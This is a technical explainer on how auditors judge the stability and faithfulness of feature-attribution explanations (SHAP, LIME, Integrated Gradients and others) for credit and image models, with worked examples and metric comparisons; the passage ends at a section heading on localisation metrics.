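# Evaluating the Quality and Stability of Explanations in Model Audits

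## What does an auditor check when checking an explanation?

Many of the models used to grant loans, read medical scans or sort text are too large for anyone to follow their arithmetic from input to output. Explanation methods instead give a short account of which parts of an input mattered most to one output. Lenders and hospitals use these explanations to justify decisions, look for faults and show regulators that a model works properly. But an explanation is also computed, and it can be wrong about the model. Even an accurate explanation can be out of date once the model is retrained.

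Both risks matter most to people who did not build the model. A *model audit* is a structured examination of a model against stated criteria by people independent of its developers. Bank supervisors already ask for something close to this. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed supervisors' guidance in several countries and found that it calls for validators from outside the development process to assess whether a model is suitable and conceptually sound. A *pre-deployment review* is an examination to decide whether a model may go into use and on what conditions. It usually covers one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's parameters at one point in training, and developers often continue training after that.

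### A loan model with two top reasons

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant. An *explainer*, the method that produces an explanation, scores four features by how much each pushed the model towards refusal: 0.40 for income, 0.30 for the debt-to-income ratio, 0.20 for payment history and 0.10 for loan size. The lender then retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed. Test accuracy is unchanged and the model still refuses the applicant, but the scores for income and the debt-to-income ratio have swapped, so the ratio is now the top reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. The letter to the applicant may therefore change too.

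In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated 10,000 loan applications in which five income features, such as salary, bonus and overtime, rose and fell together. They then trained 25 models that differed only in the randomness of their training. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. In real data from the lending platform Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs of features. Some of those features were also correlated, but one of each pair was clearly more important than the other.

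What could an auditor conclude from the changed reason? Rather little, because at least four things could have caused it.

- The new model may really weigh income and debt differently. Both explanations are then true, each of its own model.
- The explainer may be noisy. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the common explainer SHAP twice on one trained model and one refused applicant. The first run put credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration on top. The second put savings, checking account status and credit history there, with no overlap in the top three.
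- The point of comparison may have moved. In a simulated refusal from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the score for credit-seeking went from −0.18 to +0.02 when one group of approved applicants replaced another as the reference. (The paper picked this case for its pronounced change, so it is not typical.)
- One of the explanations, or both, may simply be wrong about the model.

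An unchanged top reason would not have settled much either. The explainer could have made the same mistake twice.

### How explainers produce their scores

Nearly all explainers in this field produce a *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature's influence on an output. For an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution is a *saliency map*, a heatmap over the picture.

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The size of the derivative becomes the pixel's value on the map, and one backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives.

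A derivative at a single point can mislead, though. Take the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradients along the way:

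$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature joins a set $S$ of the others, over all possible sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

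Here $d$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take values from a background set of other cases. The exact sum covers $2^{d-1}$ sets per feature, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample of those sets instead, and two runs can give different results.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores.

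Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes, the method computes the gradients of a class score with respect to the feature maps in the final convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by its average gradient, then sums the weighted maps to produce a heatmap. The heatmap is coarse because the final layer has far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

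Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) note in *OpenXAI* that LIME and SHAP only need to query the model, whereas the gradient methods need access to its internals. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can therefore use LIME and SHAP but not the gradient methods.

The explainers also measure slightly different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients credits the output's whole rise from 0 to 1 to $x_1$, because the smaller value limits the output, while the Shapley calculation credits half to each input. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input, the path from it and the way inputs are altered. They conclude that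 every attribution method makes assumptions and ask researchers to report them with the scores. An auditor should ask for these assumptions too, since explanations made under different settings are not comparable.

### Five properties that come apart

"Is this a good explanation?" bundles together at least five properties.

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the model does, and *plausible* to the degree that it matches what people know or expect about the task. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It can produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, with no guarantee that the model used any of them.

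Agarwal and colleagues describe the reverse case. In their example, the labels depend only on features A and B, but two other features, C and D, are correlated with them. A model may rely on C and D and still be accurate. An attribution that ranks C and D highest is then right about the model, but anyone who compares it with the known facts about the data will mark it wrong.

A loan officer who finds an explanation sensible has judged only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and argue for measuring faithfulness by degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test is a proxy, because what happens inside the model cannot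 be observed directly. Shanklin and colleagues show that well-known tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

*Localisation* is the degree to which a saliency map falls on an annotated region, such as a tumour outline. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and the map highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. Those leaf pixels count as misses when the map is scored against a box around the butterfly. But if the leaf helped the network recognise the butterfly, as it may well have, the map is faithful despite being poorly localised.

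*Stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. A claim of stability means little unless it specifies what changed: noise in the input, the explainer's random seed, the seed of the training run, or the number of training steps. Perfect stability is easy to achieve with a worthless explainer, such as one that gives every applicant the same four scores.

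Hwang and colleagues found a milder version of this. They tried a SHAP variant that compresses the background set into a few cluster centres, which made repeated runs agree much better. But on a large credit dataset with a decision tree, the top three features in 89% of its explanations differed by more than the researchers' threshold from a reference that used the full background, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. The compressed background defines a different quantity, so the gap isn't simply error, but it does mean that agreement between runs is no evidence of agreement with the reference. The retrained loan model may be the opposite case, where the explanations were faithful both times but unstable.

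People can disagree about whether a given change should affect an explanation. A new random seed clearly shouldn't, but new data is harder to judge. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained credit models year by year on lending records from 2015 to 2024, and notes that income or employment might carry a different weight in a downturn than in a boom. If conditions have changed in this way, an explanation that stays the same is more suspect than one that changes.

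*Usefulness* is whether the explanation helps its reader do something better. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. Its heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, although none of the heatmaps reflect how the model reached its answer. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to the person who gets it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once. A refused mortgage applicant may gain more from hearing that the loan would have been approved with 15% less debt than from a full technical account.

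An auditor needs different evidence for each property. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) separates machine-side measures, such as faithfulness and stability, from human-side measures, which need people's judgements. Software can estimate the machine-side measures from the model and the explainer. Localisation has elements of both, because a person must draw the outline before software can compute the score.

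### Four measures of similarity

To call an explanation stable, an auditor has to compare two explanations and decide how much difference is too much. Auditors mostly use four measures for this.

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of scores, treated as vectors, $\phi\cdot\phi' / (\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi'\rVert)$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and doubling every score leaves it unchanged. For the loan model it is 0.29/0.30, or 0.97.

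*Spearman rank correlation* discards the scores and keeps the order. With $D_i$ for the difference between a feature's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Two features have each moved by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.80$. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses $\rho$ alongside Kendall's tau, which is the number of feature pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is more sensitive to local swaps, and here it is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That paper ranks features by absolute size, a common practice that hides changes of sign. A feature that flips from −0.30 to +0.30 keeps its rank, even though it now counts towards refusal instead of against it.

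*Top-k Jaccard overlap* takes the $k$ highest-scoring features in each explanation and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. For the loan model, it is 1 at $k=2$, since income and debt are the top two features both times, and 0 at $k=1$, since the top feature differs. Replacing just one feature in a top five lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/6, or about 0.67.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the same fraction for regions of an image. If a saliency map highlights 100 pixels, a tumour outline contains 100, and 50 belong to both, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Someone must choose the score above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and this choice can greatly change the IoU. Suppose the four loan scores belonged to four patches of an image. With a cut-off of 0.25, the highlighted regions before and after retraining are identical and the IoU is 1, but with a cut-off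 of 0.35 they don't overlap and the IoU is 0.

So the loan explanation is almost unchanged or completely changed, depending on the measure. A useful comparison is a different change to the same scores, in which the two least important features swap ranks.

| Measure | Top two features swap: (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10) | Bottom two swap: (0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
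| Spearman rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.50 |

Cosine and Spearman give the same values in both columns, although only the first swap changes the letter's top reason. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) prefers top-k measures because whole-ranking measures treat the top and bottom of the list alike, and people mostly care about the top.

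The same thing happens with real models. Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of repeated SHAP runs by the straight-line distance between their scores, another measure of magnitude, and almost none exceeded the threshold set from randomised explanations. By top-3 overlap, 49% of the same pairs did in the worst combination of model and dataset. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, made small changes to network traffic records that left intrusion detectors' predictions unchanged. One detector's attributions stayed consistent in rank and direction, but its top features changed more than those of the other detectors.

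*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) fits more and more features into a fixed range of importance, from 0 to 0.4, and finds that the ranking becomes less reliable as the scores get closer together. A gap of 0.10 between the scores for income and debt may be large or small, depending on how much the scores vary from run to run.

The auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, based on how the explanation will be used. If the lender's letter names one reason, top-1 overlap is the relevant measure and the loan model fails. If the letter lists two reasons in no particular order, the applicant would have received the same letter from both models.

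## How can an auditor test whether an explanation is faithful?

A lender can eventually check its model's predictions against loan repayments, but an auditor can rarely check an explanation directly, because nobody knows independently which features drove the model's score. Auditors therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They treat the explanation as a prediction about the model's behaviour, change something, and check whether the model responds as predicted.

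A small model with three features, a, b and c, illustrates what the tests measure. Each feature is either present or absent. The score is 0.8 if a, b or both are present, and the presence of c adds 0.2. The input to be explained has all three features, so its score is 1.0.

### Removing features and keeping them

Suppose an explanation simply names a set of features $R$ as the important ones. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when those features are removed. *Sufficiency* measures how far it falls when everything else is removed:

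$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original output, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the named features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The sufficiency measure is confusing because a low value means that the named features were enough to keep the score up.

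Now compare two explanations of the tiny model, one naming a and the other naming c.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| {c} | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

Explanation {a} is more faithful than {c} when measured by sufficiency, but less faithful when measured by comprehensiveness. Feature a alone can produce most of the score, but b compensates when a is removed, while no feature compensates when c is removed. Shanklin and colleagues call two tests *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. They prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (described below) using a four-feature model whose score never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict doesn't depend on a model that behaves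 oddly.

The result also depends on the number of features in the explanation. With two-feature explanations, {a, b} has a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and {a, c} only 0.2, so c no longer looks so important. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a known answer, it is unclear how much of the input to remove, which leads to inconsistent evaluations.

One way round the problem is to try many sizes. A *deletion curve* plots the score as the auditor removes features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. A steep early fall suggests that the ranking is right. An *insertion curve* starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features in the same order, and here an early rise is good. The area under each curve gives a single number. A close relative, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops over $L$ removal steps, with $S_k$ for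 the top $k$ features:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr)$$

If an explanation ranks the features a, b, c and the auditor removes them in that order, the model's score starts at 1.0 and is then 1.0, 0.2 and 0, which gives an AOPC of 0.45. With the ranking c, a, b, the score after each removal is 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and AOPC is 0.35. But if the auditor stops after removing one feature, the AOPC values are 0 and 0.1, so the second ranking scores higher. No ranking of these features can exceed 0.45, so a modest AOPC doesn't prove that an explanation is bad.

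Removal tests do not work on some models. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, describe a classifier with a catch-all class for images that fit no other class. An image already in that class tends to stay there however much of it the auditor deletes, so no explanation of it can score well on the test.

### Predicting the size of the change

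An attribution has numbers as well as an order, and removal curves ignore the numbers. *Infidelity* uses them. The auditor draws a random change $I$ to the input, adds up the attributions of the changed features, weighted by the size of the change, and compares this predicted change with the observed one:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

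An infidelity of 0 is perfect, but the score depends on which changes the auditor draws, even when the model and the formula stay the same. Take two attributions for the tiny model: the Shapley values (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the drops from removing each feature alone, (0, 0, 0.2). If the auditor removes one feature at a time, the single-feature drops score 0 by construction and the Shapley values score 0.107. If the auditor draws with equal probability from all seven possible sets of features to remove, the Shapley values do better, scoring 0.091 against 0.183 for the single-feature drops.

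*Faithfulness correlation* is less sensitive to scale. The auditor removes random sets of features, all the same size, and computes the Pearson correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting drop in the model's output, so doubling every attribution doesn't change the result. But the result can depend heavily on the set size. For the Shapley values above, the correlation is exactly −1 with sets of one feature and exactly +1 with sets of two.

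The related *Faithfulness Estimate* always changes one feature or region at a time, so it would also assign −1 to these Shapley values. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies the Faithfulness Estimate to tabular classifiers and interprets −1 to mean that every feature the explanation marked as important was actually unimportant. That interpretation is wrong here because the Shapley values are correct by their own definition, and removing a and b together lowers the model's score by 80%.

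Explainers can also pass a test by construction. One test checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, as those of Integrated Gradients always do. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property pass trivially. For these methods, a pass is therefore evidence of little more than working code.

### Small nudges instead of removal

The prediction gaps in OpenXAI, the toolkit by Agarwal and colleagues, avoid removing anything. For the *prediction gap on important features* (PGI), the auditor adds a little random noise to the top $k$ features, holds the rest fixed and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability. The *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) puts the noise on all the other features instead:

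$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\,\text{noise on top }k}\,|f(x)-f(x')|, \qquad \mathrm{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\,\text{noise on the rest}}\,|f(x)-f(x')|$$

A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. OpenXAI computes both for every $k$ and reports the area under the curve, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a single $k$.

Raw PGI values mean little without a comparison. On HELOC, a dataset of consumer credit records, random attributions for a logistic regression model had a PGI of 0.039. SHAP scored 0.045, hardly better than random, while LIME and the plain gradient both scored 0.076.

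Small nudges keep the input close to real data, but they test only the model's behaviour near that input. The one-input network that motivated Integrated Gradients is flat around $x=2$, so a little noise there doesn't change the output, and PGI is zero for its only input. Small nudges also favour explainers that measure local slope, such as gradients, over explainers like SHAP that compare the input with distant reference cases. This may partly explain SHAP's poor result on HELOC.

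### Why removal creates unfamiliar inputs

When an auditor blacks out part of a photograph, the model gets an image unlike any in its training data. Its score may fall because an important feature is missing or because the black patches themselves disrupt its output. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. Zheng and colleagues found that, in tests using plain removal, completely random explanations sometimes rated higher than explanations that matched the known answer.

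The best-known fix is *ROAR*, short for RemOve And Retrain (2019). For each explainer, the researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from the whole training set, trains a new model on the damaged images and measures how much accuracy drops. Retraining makes missing pixels a familiar input. According to Zheng and colleagues, ROAR's weakness is that the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. If an explainer highlights birds accurately, removing those pixels leaves bird-shaped holes that the retrained model can learn to recognise. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the good explainer look bad. ROAR also needs a separate retrained model for every explainer.

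Later methods try to keep the changes familiar without this leak. *R-Fidelity*, first developed for models of graphs, removes only a random sample of the highlighted features, so each altered input stays closer to the original. *F-Fidelity*, from Zheng and colleagues, adds a training step:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share of each input.
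2. For each explanation, remove a random sample of the highlighted features, never exceeding that share.
3. Measure how much accuracy the fine-tuned copy loses.

The random gaps in training say nothing about the class, and one fine-tuned copy serves for all explainers.

To check whether this works, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established explainer and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, from 0 to 100%. More noise should make an explanation worse, so they knew the correct order in advance. They compared it with the order each test produced when it removed the most important pixels. These are the rank correlations for Grad-CAM explanations of a standard image network, where −1 means the test's order was exactly right and +1 means it was exactly backwards.

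| Test | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, and even F-Fidelity's ranking was some way off. This may be because noise scatters the removed pixels across the image, and many scattered holes can do more damage than one compact hole. Every method ranked the explanations correctly on both image datasets when it kept the most important pixels and removed the others.

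An important drawback of ROAR and F-Fidelity for audits is that they test a retrained or fine-tuned copy of the model under review rather than the model itself. The copy may rely on different features from the original, so if the explanation does badly, the auditor can't be sure whether it was wrong about the original or whether the copy has changed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts the responsibility on the developer instead. It defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes to within some tolerance, and if the developer trained the model on inputs with those changes or explicitly regularised it for them. Under this definition, an auditor can't establish the faithfulness of most existing models' explanations by removing parts of the input, because nobody trained those models on inputs with parts missing. The definition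 is strict, but it gives the auditor a concrete question to ask the developer: which kinds of missing input was the model trained on?

Comparisons between explainers can be unfair even when the inputs are familiar. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that explainers can differ in how much information a test removes based on their scores. The test will remove more of a text for an explainer that gives high scores to many words than for one that gives high scores to a few, regardless of which is right about the model. The paper's tests adjust for the expected loss of information.

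### Randomising the model's parameters

An auditor can also alter the model instead of the input. In a *parameter-randomisation check*, the auditor explains an input, replaces some or all of the model's trained parameters with random numbers, and explains the same input again. The new model has lost what it learned, so the explanation should change a lot. If it hardly changes, the explainer wasn't using what the model had learned. An edge detector would fail this check because it draws convincing outlines of the objects in a photograph without using a model.

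*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of these checks as ensuring that the attribution depends sufficiently on the model. This requirement is easy to meet. An explainer that used the parameters only to seed a random number generator would pass, because new parameters would produce a completely new map, even though the map would still be meaningless. A failed check is therefore more informative to the auditor than a passed one.

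Even a failed check needs careful interpretation. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) cites several independent groups that found confounding factors in the standard version of the check, and describes a pattern of strong claims about which explainers fail, followed by rebuttals. The auditor also has to choose a similarity measure for the two maps, and as the loan example showed, that choice can determine the result. The check also requires access to the model's parameters, which many outside auditors don't have.

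### Models with a known answer

The most direct test is to build a case where the correct explanation is known. In the oldest version, the researcher creates a dataset in which only certain features determine the labels, trains a model on it and checks whether the explainer finds those features. As noted earlier, however, the model may rely on correlated features instead.

Agarwal and colleagues designed a data generator, SynthGauss, to close this gap. It produces well-separated clusters of points with independent features. In each cluster it picks about a quarter of the features at random, gives them random weights and computes the labels from those features alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model must follow the planted answer, because no correlated features can substitute for the chosen ones. But the guarantee covers only the most accurate model, and ordinary training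 at best comes close to it. Independent features are also rare in real data, so an explainer may do well on SynthGauss and badly on loan data where salary and bonus rise together.

A safer option is to use a model simple enough that the auditor can read the right answer from it. OpenXAI does this with logistic regression, treating the coefficients as the right answer. On the HELOC dataset, the rankings from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients matched the coefficients perfectly. LIME had a rank correlation of 0.946 with the coefficients, and SHAP only 0.291.

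SHAP is probably not as bad as a comparison with a linear model's coefficients suggests. When the features are independent, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the background average, so a feature with a large coefficient gets a score near zero if the applicant is close to average on it. The coefficients measure how fast the output changes with each feature, while SHAP was built to measure how far each feature moves the applicant's output from the average output.

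In the same experiments, Integrated Gradients again matched the coefficients perfectly on Adult Income, a census dataset, while LIME's rank correlation with them was 0.876. Yet LIME had slightly better prediction gaps, with a PGI of 0.126 against 0.124 and a PGU of 0.063 against 0.065. An auditor who picked the explainer with the best gaps would therefore have picked one that ranked some features wrongly.

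Rule-based models allow an even simpler check. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains approvals by lending models made of explicit rules. If an explanation is faithful, the model should also approve every other applicant who fits it. The paper therefore used the explanations to make predictions on test data and measured the false positive rate. For LIME, the rate was 19.78% on the FICO credit data, 15.71% on German Credit and 3.33% on a third loan dataset. It was necessarily zero for explanations taken from the model's own rules. The check suits lending well because people tend to read a reason as a general rule, but LIME fits its scores only to applicants similar to the one being explained and was not meant to hold for everyone.

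### Unreliable tests, or different questions?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on models for which they already knew the correct explanation. They trained decision trees on synthetic 128-by-128-pixel images of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its output by checking one pixel after another, so they could read off which pixels it had used. They weighted each pixel by impurity, a standard measure of how well a split sorts the training data, and treated the result as a perfect explanation. They then ran four metrics on 2,000 images with a plain black background and 2,000 with textured backgrounds, where blacking out a region makes the image less like the training data.

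| Metric | Score they expected | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

They concluded that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Some of these shortfalls may not be due to flaws in the metrics. Region Perturbation is a form of AOPC, and the best possible ranking for the three-feature model reached only 0.45, so a perfect explanation should not be expected to score 1. The weights are also open to question, because impurity describes how useful a pixel was across the training data, while faithfulness correlation concerns how far the output moves for one image. The two can differ without either being wrong. The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 on textured backgrounds is harder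 to attribute to something other than the metric, although the tree was also different for the textured images.

Shanklin and colleagues argue directly against the view that disagreement between tests just shows that the tests are unreliable. They write each test in a common form, which they call a *faithfulness functional*:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

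To test an explanation $e$ of an input $x$, an auditor draws comparisons $\omega$ from a distribution $\nu$, applies an assessment rule $\ell$ to the model's response to each, and combines the results with an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$. The distribution and the two rules make up the specification $\Sigma$. Eight existing tests can be rewritten in this form so that each ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six are enough to show the pattern.

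| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | Drop in score, larger is better | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the named features | Drop in score, smaller is better | Mean |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top $k$ features, for several $k$ | Drop in score, larger is better | Mean |
| PGI | Inputs with noise on the top features | Absolute change, larger is better | Mean |
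| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared gap between predicted and observed change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with a random set of features replaced | Observed drop, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |

The tests disagree because they define different quantities, not because they measure the same quantity imperfectly. In the three-feature model, the comprehensiveness of {a} is exactly 0 and its sufficiency is exactly 0.2, with no measurement error to remove. Shanklin and colleagues also reject the view that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, since all eight tests judge an explanation against the model's actual outputs. They conclude that everyone shares the general idea but that the idea is incomplete. A list of features can mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough for the output", and the reader can't tell from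 the list which is meant.

On this account, an auditor has to justify the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of grounds: the explanation's form and what it is supposed to explain, what the rules require it to disclose, and what the disclosure is for. Their example is the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants, but the reasoning also applies elsewhere. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting a hospital's logo from its X-rays would change a diagnosis needs a test like comprehensiveness, while a doctor who wants to know whether the visible lesion alone would have led to the same diagnosis needs one like sufficiency.

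I find this persuasive for the three-feature model, where unreliability can't be the cause of the disagreement. But no purpose justifies ROAR's ranking when it places pure noise above a sensible heatmap. Shanklin and colleagues leave room for such errors. They accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be matters of measurement, and their functional doesn't cover tests like ROAR that change the model. An auditor could also abuse the idea by running eight tests, keeping the most flattering one and thinking of a purpose afterwards. To prevent this, an auditor should write down the purpose and the test before seeing any scores.

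### Testing the tests

An auditor who uses an explainer to understand an opaque model, and then a metric to check the explainer, has to trust the metric as well. The open-source library Quantus implements most of these metrics, so auditors can easily run them without knowing how reliable they are.

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus to test whether a metric for evaluating explanations is reliable. Because there are no known correct explanations to compare against, they check the metric's consistency in two situations. If they change the input or the model's parameters so slightly that the predicted class stays the same, the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay the same too. If they change them enough to alter the predicted class, the scores should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus averages four measures, two for each situation, into a score from 0 to 1, where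 1 is ideal.

They tested ten metrics in this way, and none reached 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Pixel-Flipping, a deletion-curve test, scored 0.698, the parameter-randomisation check 0.697, and faithfulness correlation 0.480. Faithfulness correlation did worst on ranking. After the slight changes, an explainer kept its rank about a third of the time, compared with about 70% for Pixel-Flipping. Randomly reshuffling the three explainers in the comparison would also have kept each one's rank a third of the time.

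A high score on MetaQuantus shows that a metric is consistent. It doesn't show that the metric measures faithfulness, which Hedström and colleagues say they can't establish without known answers. For example, a metric that ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence in its original prediction would barely move under slight changes and would fall after large ones, so it could score close to 1. MetaQuantus is therefore better for rejecting metrics than for confirming that they measure faithfulness.

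Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, studied agreement between metrics on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explainers and 20 metrics to images, 3D volumes and point clouds. With different datasets and model architectures, that makes 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes and three measure complexity. For each combination, Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics in one group agreed about an explainer's rank significantly more than random rankings would. The metrics usually did for three explainers, including two versions of SHAP, but for four others they did in only about 27% of cases on images.

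One method that explains transformer models through their attention weights ranked first out of 17 on images by three faithfulness metrics and last by sufficiency. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness, but its rank on images still ranged from 1st to 11th depending on the faithfulness metric. A vendor who could choose the metric could therefore make a reasonable case for almost any of these explainers.

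Klein and colleagues recommend ranking explainers by many metrics and reporting both the average rank and the spread. The spread is valuable because it shows when the metrics disagree, which the average can hide. If the metrics measure different things, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, an explainer can have a good average rank and still do badly on the one thing its user needs. Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, only compares 17 explainers with each other, so the best of them could still be unfaithful.

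Auditors should also avoid relying on a single score because developers can optimise an explanation for it directly. Decker and colleagues do this by taking the attributions from several explainers and finding the weighted average with the lowest infidelity, which is a quick calculation. They prove that the infidelity of any such average is no higher than the same weighted average of the individual explainers' infidelities. This is a reasonable way to improve explanations, but a developer who has used infidelity to choose an explanation can't also offer its low infidelity as independent evidence, just as a model's accuracy on its training data doesn't show how it will do on new cases. The auditor should ask which metrics the developer tuned for and use a different one.

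## What do localisation metrics show, and when do they mislead?

Faithfulness tests can take a lot of computing, and they often disagree with each other. A simpler check for images takes less computing. For example, a radiologist outlines a tumour, and software measures how much of the saliency map falls inside the outline. This requires no retraining or altered images, and the result is easy to understand. But the software compares the map with the outline without querying the model, so a high score is only indirect evidence of what the model used.

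### Five metrics on a 4-by-4 image

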